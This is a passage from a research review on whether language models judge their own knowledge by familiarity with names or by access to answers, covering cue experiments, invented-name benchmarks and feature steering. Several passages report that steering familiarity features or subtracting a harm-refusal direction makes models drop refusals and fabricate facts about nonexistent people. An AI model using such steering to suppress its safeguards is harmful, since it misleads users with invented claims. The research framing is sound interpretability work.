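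That one token corrected between 22% and 49% of the errors on three English question sets, and more than 40% in every model except the three least accurate. Qwen2.5 7B got 6,519 of 12,411 questions wrong, and the token corrected 43.5% of those errors. It also made 7.7% of the model's correct answers wrong.

Three controls show that the gain depends on the token being correct. A random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 points on average. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by less than a point in either direction. The most informative control used the model's most likely wrong first token, which narrows the possible answers in much the same way as the correct one. On 5,262 TriviaQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.3% with no cue, 86.1% with the correct token and 51.7% with the wrong one.

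### How much the token gives away

The correct first token also gives the model a clue to the answer. Someone who never knew the capital of Australia might guess Canberra from "Can". So if a model corrects an error after seeing the first token, that is weak evidence that it had stored the answer.

Sok and colleagues tested this with a "crossed-cue control". They paired questions that had the same type of answer and gave each question the first token of its own answer and, separately, the first token of its partner's. For instance, a question about Australia's capital and one about Kenya's would each get the starts of "Canberra" and "Nairobi". Every token serves once as the right cue and once as a wrong one, which cancels out the effect of some tokens being easy to continue whatever the question. They used only questions where the right token was not among the model's own likely openings,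 and they compared right and wrong starts to which the model had assigned about equal probability.

Llama 3.1 8B abandoned its original answer on 74% of the questions when given the start of the right answer and on 78% when given the start of a wrong one, so following a cue does not show that the model knows the answer. Across four models, the continuation was more confident after the right start than after the wrong one on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Models therefore often have some information linking the question to the right answer, even when they would not have begun that answer themselves. However, the wrong start produced the more confident continuation on at least a third of the questions.

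Comparing these results with step-by-step reasoning gives a rough idea of how much is guesswork. Models reasoned through each question 16 times, and one correct answer was taken as a sign that the model had the fact stored. Giving models the first token of the answer recovered about 60% of the errors that passed this test. It also recovered 27% of the remaining errors in Llama 3.1 8B and 34% in the 70B version. Some of those may be stored facts that the reasoning missed, but many are probably lucky guesses.

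### Joining the token to a judgment

Sok and colleagues did not ask the models beforehand whether they knew the answers. Adding that step would make their method a test of the accounts, because the method sorts errors by whether the model could nearly reach the correct answer. In Nelson and colleagues' version of direct access, a recovered error is a good candidate for a fact strong enough to produce a feeling of knowing but too weak to be recalled.

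1. Ask for the judgment in its own context and record J.
2. Ask the question in a separate context, and keep the questions the model gets wrong.
3. Ask those questions again with the first token of the answer in place, and mark which errors the token corrects.
4. Compare J on corrected and uncorrected errors, using only questions with equally familiar names.

The model never sees the token while judging, so the token can't influence J. Direct access predicts a higher J on the errors that the token corrects, while cue familiarity predicts no difference once the names match. Qwen2.5 7B's 6,519 errors would be enough to test this. With groups of 2,836 and 3,683, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is below 0.01, and a large sample would remain after matching.

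The first token may be enough of a clue to produce the answer without the question. To check for this, an experimenter could replace the question with a bare request of the same type, such as "Name a novelist", supply the same first token, and drop any question whose answer still appears. The groups should also match in first-token length, because longer first tokens gave larger gains.

If J is higher on the corrected errors, the next step is to check the model's uncertainty about how to begin its answer. In all 16 models, the spread of probability over possible first tokens predicted whether an answer would be right, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.83. A judgment could track that spread without access to the correct answer. Comparing errors with a similar spread would separate this effect from access to the answer.

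Models are poor at finding the right first character on their own. When Llama 3.1 8B started an answer with each of 36 letters and digits and chose among the results by its own probabilities, exact-match accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%, although the candidates included a correct answer for 64.2% of questions. On questions where the model's own first character was wrong, it continued from the right one more confidently than from its own choice only 39.9% of the time, so choosing by confidence usually favors the wrong answer.

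### Wrong answers that keep coming back

A knowledge judgment might therefore be high because the model can easily reach a wrong answer. Among the 1,149 trivia questions that Fu and colleagues' trained model always got wrong, J depended on the share of the 16 samples that gave the most common wrong answer.

| Share giving the same wrong answer | Questions | Average J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 840 | 0.413 |
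| 0.2 to 0.4 | 178 | 0.486 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 71 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 29 | 0.591 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 31 | 0.808 |

J rises at every step although accuracy is zero throughout. Marking errors could account for part of the top group's score. When a model gives the same answer at least 13 times out of 16 and that answer is marked wrong, the marking is sometimes at fault, because the accepted answers omit a valid form of the name or are out of date. The top group has only 31 questions, so anyone could check them by hand. This objection applies less to the middle groups, where J also rises.

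The first-token results also show that a model can still contain the answer when none of its samples are correct. An experimenter could combine the two methods by supplying the first token on all 1,149 questions and testing whether J follows how consistently the model gives the same wrong answer, how easily it can recover the right one, or both.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They trained 10 open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. They then tested the models on topics absent from training. The format let them calculate two quantities exactly. *Accuracy* is the probability on the correct option. *Consistency* measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

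consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. With four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly has a consistency of 0. A model that puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Training raised the correlation to 0.73, but on medical questions Qwen3.5 9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its predictions were far too high where it reliably chose a wrong option, and they never fell below the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. Most of the models showed the same pattern on science questions.

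Arithmetic was the exception. After the same model was trained on other arithmetic problems, its predictions on easy multiplication correlated at 0.99 with accuracy. When Yax and colleagues gave arithmetic-trained models science or medical questions, the models' predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Predictions tracked accuracy more closely when the test questions were more like the training questions.

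They suggest that a model learns from training how well it does on particular kinds of question, as an outside observer might, and that this knowledge doesn't extend to other kinds. If so, even the near-perfect arithmetic predictions don't depend on direct access to individual answers. The same thing may have happened when Fu and colleagues retrained judgments after an update, since their training and test questions both came from TriviaQA.

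The prediction might have copied the answer the model was about to give. To check, the researchers trained a version that read the model's internal state halfway through the network. This version still tracked consistency but lost most of its ability to track accuracy.

### How far this supports Koriat

Koriat's account fits well with the finding that judgments rise with the consistency of wrong answers. It also fits the effects of wrong letters in his recall study and of incorrect sentences in Fu and colleagues' prompts. An account in which only the correct answer matters explains none of these results.

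A defender of direct access could still reply that training text contains mistakes, so a model may have stored a wrong answer as firmly as it stores right ones. A monitor that checks whether *some* answer is stored would then be working as intended when it responds to a wrong one. Yax and colleagues similarly argue that a confident false belief may look the same as a true one from the inside. The wrong-answer results rule out a monitor that detects correctness, but not one that detects the strength of the model's favourite answer.

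Consistency also differs from the amount that comes to mind. In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's experiments, having many candidates raised judgments, but in the models, scattered answers went with the lowest J. The models' pattern looks more like Schreiber and Nelson's opposite result with word lists, and it fits the part of Koriat's theory about how easily material comes to mind.

An experimenter could test whether J depends on the number of candidate answers or on their agreement by fine-tuning a model on wrong answers. Each question in one set would appear eight times with the same wrong answer, and each question in a matched set would appear eight times with a different wrong answer each time. Both sets would be equally familiar and neither would contain the right answer, so J should be equal if it depends on cue familiarity or on a monitor for correct answers. If J depends on how many candidates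 the model retrieves, it should be higher after eight different answers. If it depends on how strongly one candidate dominates, it should be higher after the repeated answer. Results so far point to the dominance of one candidate.

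## Nonexistent names, and famous names with obscure details

Experimenters can also look for questions where familiarity and knowledge already differ, without changing the model or the prompt. Questions about invented names are the easiest to produce, and researchers have built large tests from them because a model can't have stored any facts about those names. But all three accounts predict a "no" for these questions, as they do for *The Salt Ledgers of Orvane*, so a correct "I don't know" doesn't help to choose between the accounts.

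A "yes" to an invented name is slightly more informative, because a monitor that checks for a stored answer should never produce that response. The "yes" could still come from a general bias towards "yes" or from familiar words in the name.

Questions about unknown details of familiar names, or known facts about rare names, separate familiarity from access to the answer, but they take more work to find than invented names. Invented names are useful for checking these questions.

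### Making a name that nobody has used

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built 62,411 nonexistent names and technical terms from pieces of real ones and used them to test 21 models. For terms, they joined parts of real words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", and then replaced a word in a real term with the result, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, they found short word sequences that recur across real names of one kind, such as "Battle for", and attached rarer pieces to them to make names such as "Battle for Wagner".

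They then searched for every candidate in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and books, and dropped any that appeared there. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* takes similar care over 240 invented Polish names. Together the two suggest these rules:

1. Build each name from pieces of real names of the same type. Type matters because a model may treat people and places differently. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, refused 52–64% of the time when asked about real Polish people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about real cities.
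2. Search a web-scale corpus in several capitalisations and keep only names with no exact match. The ideal corpus is the model's own training text, which is possible with OLMo-7B because its developers trained it on Dolma. For other models a count of zero is only an estimate, and this version of Dolma stops in 2023.
3. Match the length in tokens, using each model's own way of splitting text. In the Polish set, length alone separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.52, which is chance.
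4. Measure how much the spelling gives away by training a simple classifier on letter sequences alone. On the Polish names it reached 0.786 even though their lengths matched, so a model could spot many invented names by their look.
5. Ask people to rate the names. Two raters found Jung and Gonen's invented terms as plausible and specific as rare real ones. They found the invented names of events and works plausible but less specific. This was a small check, on 50 terms and 60 names.

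People should read the benchmark's list of names because some are oddly worded. A model might reject "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" for that reason, regardless of what it knows about sporting events.

### How models treat invented names

Jung and Gonen asked about each item in several ways. They used another language model to grade the replies and counted every reply that didn't abstain as an error. The table shows the error rates for five of the models on a subset of 1,060 invented terms.

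| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what the term means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |

The terms are the same in both columns, so their familiarity can't explain the difference. A question about a term's meaning implies that it has one, and models often accept this. A knowledge judgment usually contains a factual question, so it has the same kind of built-in assumption. An experimenter who compares real with invented names should therefore use the same wording for both.

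The two open models with the lowest error rates on the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more often on common real terms. Their low error rates may therefore come partly from abstaining more in general.

Jung and Gonen propose invented names as a stand-in for rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and item type, abstention on invented names correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare names and at 0.32 with abstention on common names. This is useful for predicting when a model will decline to answer. It doesn't help with the rare names a model knows something about, because the researchers recorded only whether the model abstained on them, not whether it could answer.

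### Varying the pieces

None of these studies has compared invented names made from common pieces with invented names made from rare pieces. The model knows nothing about either set, so if it judges by direct access, its judgment score J should be the same for both. If it judges by cue familiarity, J should be higher for the names with common pieces, much as people who had practised with 25 and 39 were more inclined to choose "retrieve" for 25 × 39.

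Koriat's account also predicts a difference if names with common pieces bring more to mind, which they might. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that abstained and found that 23 still made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 included something false. The experimenter would need to sample answers for both sets and check whether the names with common pieces produce more candidates, or the same candidate more often.

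### Invented places and fictional ones

Names from fiction can be familiar even though they refer to nothing real. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" with statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." To control for spelling, they made one set of invented statements with the letter-pair frequencies of the fictional statements and another with those of ordinary true and false statements.

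In one experiment, researchers put 100 statements of one kind before a true statement and asked 21 models whether the true statement was true, false or neither. They measured how often models stopped calling a statement true when they had called it true without the added text. For statements about cities, the median rate was 51% to 53% after invented statements, 27% after fictional ones, and 17% when the fictional statements were all true within their stories. The ordering was the same for word definitions but less clear for statements about medical treatments.

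The question stayed the same, so the familiarity of the surrounding text seems to have changed the reply. This resembles the fall in J after unrelated words in Fu and colleagues' experiment, and it is ambiguous in the same way, because a hundred statements about nonexistent cities may make "neither true nor false" look like the expected answer. The models were also judging statements, not their own knowledge. The result is mainly a reason not to mix invented and real names in one prompt, since the invented names could change the replies about the real ones.

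### Familiar athletes and unreliable facts

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, shows how much a model's familiarity with a name can exceed its knowledge of the person or place named. Brzezinka asked four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, "Who is X?" about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes. The study also covered cities, writers and musicians.

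Before the model produced any answer, Brzezinka recorded the activity of its neurons at the last token of the question and measured how concentrated it was. The calculation squares each neuron's activation and divides it by the total, which gives a share p for each neuron, and then adds up the squared shares:

concentration = Σ p²

The first measure would be 1 if one neuron had all the activity and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons shared it equally. A second measure used the entropy of the same shares. The table gives whichever measure better distinguished famous athletes from invented ones, and the number of famous athletes each model described correctly. Another language model graded five answers per athlete.

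| Model size | AUROC, famous against invented | All five right, strict marking | All five right, lenient marking | At least three right, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 | 19 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 | 33 | 41 |

The separation was nearly perfect at every size, while reliability rose steeply with size. Brzezinka searched many layers for the best measurement, which inflates the AUROC, but the same search on randomly relabelled names rarely got above about 0.71. Spelling isn't the main explanation, because famous athletes separated from obscure real ones just as well (0.97 to 1.00). Some of the signal seems to come from the form of the names, though, since obscure real athletes separated from invented ones at 0.70 to 0.82.

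The score of 0 of 42 understates what the smallest model knew. The strict marker counted an athlete as wrong if any of the five answers contained an error, and it made no allowance for answers cut off at 64 tokens. By the most lenient count in the table, the same model's descriptions were usually acceptable for 19 of the 42 athletes. Even by that count, it was wrong about most of them, although its activity separated all four groups of famous names from invented ones almost perfectly.

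This kind of signal would be a poor basis for a "yes". Among the famous athletes, it separated right answers from wrong ones inconsistently, and often no better than noise. A classifier trained on the 11B model's internal activity reached 0.93, but that figure comes from only 9 athletes the model got wrong and 33 it got right.

Brzezinka didn't ask the models whether they knew the athletes, so the study shows that information about familiarity is present in the models, but not that they use it to judge what they know. The Bielik models made almost no use of it in their answers. Their 2,520 answers, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, included two refusals and one hedged reply. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusing. But Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompts, refused all five times for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure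 ones, and 7 of the famous ones.

### Why page views are a rough measure

Selecting questions by popularity alone would not separate familiarity from knowledge, since people write more about popular subjects. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* sorted 1,200 real Polish names into ten groups by their Wikipedia page views. On a sample of these names, Bielik 11B answered correctly 6% of the time in the least-viewed group and 68% in the most-viewed group.

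Page views also measure what people look up, while a model learns only from the text its developers chose. In the Polish-trained models, an internal familiarity score correlated with page views at 0.28 to 0.57. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, which aren't focused on Polish, the correlation was at most 0.11. The most direct comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained further on Polish text. For the same names and page views, the correlation was 0.19 before the extra training and 0.36 after.

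Brzezinka's control test with Gemma-4 also shows that a model may know little about athletes the experimenter considers famous. The athletes were famous in Poland, but the strict marker passed only 3 of the 42 for one size of Gemma and 7 for the other, and the models' internal activity separated the famous names from the invented ones less well.

Counting matches in a training corpus reflects what the model read more closely than page views do. An experimenter can count the documents that contain the name and those that contain both the name and the answer. A player who appears in 500 documents, only one of which gives his birthplace, is familiar to the model, but it probably can't recall where he was born. Page views alone would not distinguish him from a similarly popular player whose birthplace appears in 400 documents.

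### Finding familiar names with unknown details

When Ni and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on basketball players' birthplaces, the players it got right and wrong were almost equally famous, with medians of 9 and 7 Wikipedia language editions. But the player and the birthplace appeared together in a median of 3 Wikipedia documents for the right answers and 1 for the wrong ones.

To turn such questions into a test set, an experimenter needs to do four things.

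1. **Check that the name is familiar to this model**, using its count in the training text or the probability that the model gives it, instead of relying on its fame.
2. **Choose a detail that the model knows for similar people.** Birthplaces qualify if it gets many other players' birthplaces right. An assassin's shoe size doesn't.
3. **Confirm that the model doesn't know the answer.** If the true accuracy is 5%, a model will still get 0 out of 32 about 19% of the time. With 100 answers, that chance falls below 1%. Asking in several wordings, and supplying the first token of the answer as Sok and colleagues did, would catch some facts that the model has stored but doesn't usually produce.
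4. **Ask the same question about invented players.** Only 13% of GPT-3.5's wrong birthplaces were different from one another, and they were mostly well-known cities. If a model says "Chicago" for a player who doesn't exist, then its "Chicago" for a real player isn't good evidence that it knows.

The last check also affects how to interpret a "yes". If the model can produce a famous city for every player, Koriat's account and cue familiarity both predict "yes". The experimenter can separate the two by comparing players for whom the model repeatedly gives the same city with players for whom its answers vary.

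A stronger version asks two questions about each name. Suppose a model knows player A's birthplace but not his college, and player B's college but not his birthplace. If the model has direct access to its answers, J should be higher on the two questions it can answer. Neither the familiarity of the names nor the type of question can explain this pattern, because each name and each type appears once with a known answer and once with an unknown one. However, the model may have seen "player A" and "birthplace" together more often than "player A" and "college", which would make the birthplace question more familiar as a whole. To control for this, an experimenter has to train the model on the facts.

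### Finding rare names with known facts

Rare names with known facts are harder to find, and none of the studies above collected a set of them. At Bielik 11B's 6% accuracy on the least-viewed names, a simple search would have to cover roughly 3,300 names to find 200 right answers, and some of those would be lucky guesses.

It is quicker to start from a famous answer and look for a rare name that leads to it. The Boardwalk club is a useful cue because texts that mention it are likely to mention Oasis too. A corpus search can find more names that have few matches, most of them in documents that also contain the answer. Jung and Gonen counted a name as rare if it had at most 15 matches in Dolma, which is a reasonable cut-off here too.

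The experimenter then uses the model's answers to choose which names to keep. A suitable rule is the 85% threshold from earlier work on "highly known" facts, confirmed with a fresh set of answers. The experimenter should also test each question with an invented name in place of the rare one. If a model answers "Oasis" to "Which famous band played their first gig at the Lanternhouse club?", the words "famous band" are enough to prompt the answer, and the question should be dropped.

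To interpret J on the remaining questions, the experimenter also needs questions of the same kind, about equally rare names, that have no known answer. Without them, a high J could mean only that the model says "yes" to any question about a club.

### When the wrong answer is the famous one

The answer can be famous as well as the name in the question. This matters mainly for Koriat's account, because a famous wrong answer may come to mind easily regardless of that name.

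In the tests by Ni and colleagues, 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more famous than the right ones, though this varied a great deal by subject. On birthplaces, the wrong cities had a median of 186 language editions and the right ones 75. On film directors, the right answers were typically more famous, with a median of 21 editions compared with 5 for the wrong ones.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* varied the fame of the wrong options while keeping each multiple-choice question and its right answer the same. One version used ordinary wrong options, and another, the "popular trap", used only wrong options with more Wikipedia page views than the right answer.

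| Model | Accuracy, ordinary options | Accuracy, popular trap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% |

Famous wrong options lowered the scores of the two commercial models by 6 to 7 points but did not lower those of the four open models. The paper emphasises a correlation of −0.89 between correctness and the fame of the chosen option in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Most of this correlation comes from the design, because the right option is always the least famous, so a model that errs always picks a more famous one.

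DeepSeek-V2-Lite's wrong answers are better evidence that it was drawn to famous options. It was wrong on 69% of the trap questions. If it had spread those errors evenly over the three wrong options, the two most famous options would have made up 46% of all its answers, but they made up 66%. So fame affected which mistakes the model made, even though it didn't make mistakes more common.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a theory in which fame should also make mistakes more common. In their main test, a description fits two similar scientists until one added fact rules out one of them. The theory predicts that the model will choose between them largely by how common each association is in its training text:

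P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ (frequency of the wrong association / frequency of the right one) × (confidence ratio)

The confidence ratio compares how strongly each association leads to its own answer, and the theory assumes that it is at least 1. If the wrong association is ten times as common as the right one, the wrong answer should be at least about ten times as likely. Across eight set-ups of commercial and open models, error rates on 2,925 questions ran from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone. This shows that a model can fail to use what it knows, but testing whether the more famous scientist attracted the errors requires the error rate at each level of difference in fame.

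The results for film directors and for the open models on the popular trap show that famous wrong answers don't always attract more errors. Fame may have two opposing effects. A famous candidate comes to mind more easily, but the model also knows more about it, which makes it easier to rule out. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* suggests a similar explanation for the model whose accuracy rose, which is that a world-famous option unrelated to the question may be easy to reject. Hu and colleagues also expect their prediction to fail where the training text often discusses two candidates together, because the model may have learned to tell them apart.

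Fame might matter most when a model knows little about the subject. GPT-3.5 did worst on birthplaces, where its wrong answers leaned most towards famous places. But the commercial models knew the most and still lost accuracy in the trap, which is evidence against this explanation.

Confidence didn't rise with the fame of the option a model chose, but it also didn't fall when that option was almost certainly wrong. Averaged across models, confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for famous ones. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the questions, since only 4% to 10% of the right answers were in the most famous band.

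All of these figures are for answers the model had already chosen. To extend them to knowledge judgments, an experimenter could collect J first, sort the questions by the model's most frequent wrong answer, and compare famous wrong answers with obscure ones that recur equally often. Koriat's account predicts a higher J for the famous ones only if their fame makes them come to mind more easily. If J depends only on how often an answer recurs, it should be the same for both groups.

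## Changing the familiarity signal inside the model

The experiments so far change the text a model reads or the facts it holds, or they select questions where familiarity and knowledge already differ. Unlike psychologists studying people, experimenters can also find a signal inside a language model that responds to known names, turn it up or down while the model reads the same question, and measure the model's judgment of what it knows separately from its answer.

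If the cue-familiarity account is right, strengthening the familiarity signal should raise J even when the model can't answer, and weakening it should lower J even on questions the model still gets right. If the direct-access account is right, J should change only if the model's answers also change.

### Finding a feature for known names

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns from a catalogue of thousands. Each pattern, or *feature*, is inactive on most tokens, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as text about undisclosed information. An experimenter can then *steer* the model by adding a feature's pattern to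 the list:

new state = old state + α × pattern

where α sets the strength.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They called a name known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

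Each feature's score was the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The researchers then ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature specific to basketball would rank low. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the top known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

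Steering with these features changed how often Gemma 2 2B declined to answer. Without steering, it refused some of 100 questions about unknown names. With the unknown-name feature turned up, it refused almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known player. The known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss.

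The features also affected the attention heads (components of the model) that recall facts by copying a name's attributes to the point where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-name feature weakened their attention to names, even ones the model knew, and turning up the known-name feature strengthened it.

This has the same problem as priming with related words. If the feature controls how well a model retrieves facts, turning it down could make the model both less accurate and less likely to judge that it knows the answer, as direct access predicts. Ferrando and colleagues measured the heads' attention but not whether the steered model gave fewer correct answers, so their results don't show whether this happened.

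Their closest approach to a knowledge judgment was the prompt "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", with other types and names in the same slots. They recorded the difference Δ between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" before it converts scores into probabilities, which gives J directly:

J = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Turning up the unknown-name feature lowered Δ for known names. Turning up the known-name feature raised Δ only slightly for unknown names, for which the model already leaned towards "yes". Raising Δ by 1 moves J from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.95 to 0.98, so results for a model that says "yes" to nearly everything should include Δ as well as J.

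The model is also asked whether it knows a player, not whether it can answer a particular question about him. Familiarity is a reasonable basis for answering the first question, so an effect on that answer is weaker evidence about the second.

### The "can't answer" default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic described a fuller mechanism in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, traced which features influenced which on individual prompts, and tested the resulting diagrams by changing features in the original model.

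When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. The tracing suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the model as an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen their activity. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball".

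Turning up the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the unknown-name features didn't make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the other interventions needed strengths well above the features' ordinary values. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

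In the most relevant case, the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and co-author of the study. On the Karpathy question, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model refuse. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised the name and suppressed its default refusal without having an answer.

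The cue-familiarity account predicts this result for a familiar name with an unknown answer. But one wrong reply to a single prompt doesn't establish that the model couldn't name a real paper of Karpathy's on another attempt. Koriat's account also fits, because the model may have retrieved a famous deep learning paper as a candidate, and this may have supported the decision to answer. Repeated sampling would show whether the model usually names the same wrong paper.

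The default also differs between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B does the reverse, attempting an answer unless something prompts it to abstain. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and none of the 32,768 features in the catalogue marked an invented answer. The study suggests that the default depends on the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. An experimenter who records only refusals could therefore mistake a difference in training for a difference in self-knowledge. J avoids some of this problem because it is defined even for a model that never refuses.

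### Steering a model that refuses in Polish

The Polish-trained models described earlier contain a strong familiarity signal but almost never decline to answer, so there are too few refusals to steer. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka therefore asked the Polish questions of Gemma-4-12B, the only model in that study that refused.

Brzezinka used a simpler method than a sparse autoencoder, subtracting the model's average internal state on obscure and invented athletes from its average on famous ones. The result is a single *direction* that separates the groups. Brzezinka added or subtracted it at layer 30 while the model answered "Who is X?" about 42 athletes of each kind. The table gives the share of questions the model refused to answer.

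| Athletes | No steering | Towards "familiar" | Towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

The refusal rate rose or fell steadily with the strength of the steering. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and turned the text into nonsense, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. When steered towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist.

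Brzezinka chose the famous group by fame rather than by testing what the model knew, and Gemma-4 had passed the strict marking described earlier on few of these athletes. The direction therefore probably carries less information about answers than one based on correct replies would, which makes this result better evidence for familiarity than Ferrando and colleagues' result.

The experiment still doesn't show that Gemma-4 normally decides this way. Brzezinka steered every token, including those the model produced while answering, so the direction may have affected the wording of the reply as well as a judgment made beforehand. Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it. Results without steering give some support to the idea that the model normally relies on familiarity. The familiarity signal separated the famous athletes the model refused to describe from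 the others with an AUROC of 0.955, but it hardly predicted refusals among obscure and invented athletes (about 0.6).

### Swapping real names for fictional ones

Questions about known and unknown names can differ in other ways too, and the direction may reflect those differences. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, controlled for this by swapping only the name in each question. For example, they changed "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" to "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?", a title from a collection of invented facts.

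They computed a direction from 64 such pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3-4B. Adding the direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more often, and in some layers this happened with real names as well as fictional ones. Subtracting it made the model abstain less. A direction computed from unmatched sets of questions had a consistently smaller effect, and random directions had no effect. The matched design is worth copying.

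The same study shows that such a direction isn't purely about knowledge. The researchers computed a second direction from harmful and harmless requests. When they subtracted it while the model answered a question about a fictional film character, the model stopped expressing doubt and named an actress who doesn't exist. The similarity between the knowledge and harm directions was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. That is small, but the similarity between two random directions in a model of this size would typically differ from 0 by only about 0.02. Part of what steering changes may therefore be a general readiness to decline.

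Swapping the name changes familiarity and knowledge together, so these pairs fall in the two cells of the earlier table where every account makes the same prediction. Itai and colleagues also counted only abstentions, without checking whether the remaining answers were correct. Their method is a cleaner way to build a direction, but their results don't show whether the direction represents a familiar name or an available answer.

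### Steering against the values a model produces itself

Ferrando and colleagues steered with an α of 400 to 550, which adds a pattern with about twice the magnitude of the model's entire internal state at that token. A change that large may affect behaviour through mechanisms the model doesn't otherwise use. Che and Li (2026) tested this on the same features in Gemma 2 2B in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*

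They first reproduced the original effect. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstention by 46 points, from 33% to 79%, on 400 questions about unknown names. Then they changed the feature only on the name's last token. Setting it near the top of the range it reaches on ordinary text changed abstention by 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the value that the published steering reaches raised abstention by 12 points. The gap between 12 and 46 points suggests that much of the published effect came from steering the tokens after the name, close to where the reply begins.

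Their second test copied values between questions. They paired a question about a known name with one of the same type about an unknown name, and wrote the feature's value from the unknown name into the known one ("copying in"). They also did the reverse ("taking out"). If the model relies on the feature, these swaps should move abstention by much of the natural gap between the two kinds of question:

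fraction transferred = change in abstention after copying / natural gap

The table converts their fractions into percentage points. The "broad direction" is a difference of averages, like the one Brzezinka used.

| What they copied | Natural gap | Copying in | Taking out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
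| Broad direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 | 7.5 | 16.9 |
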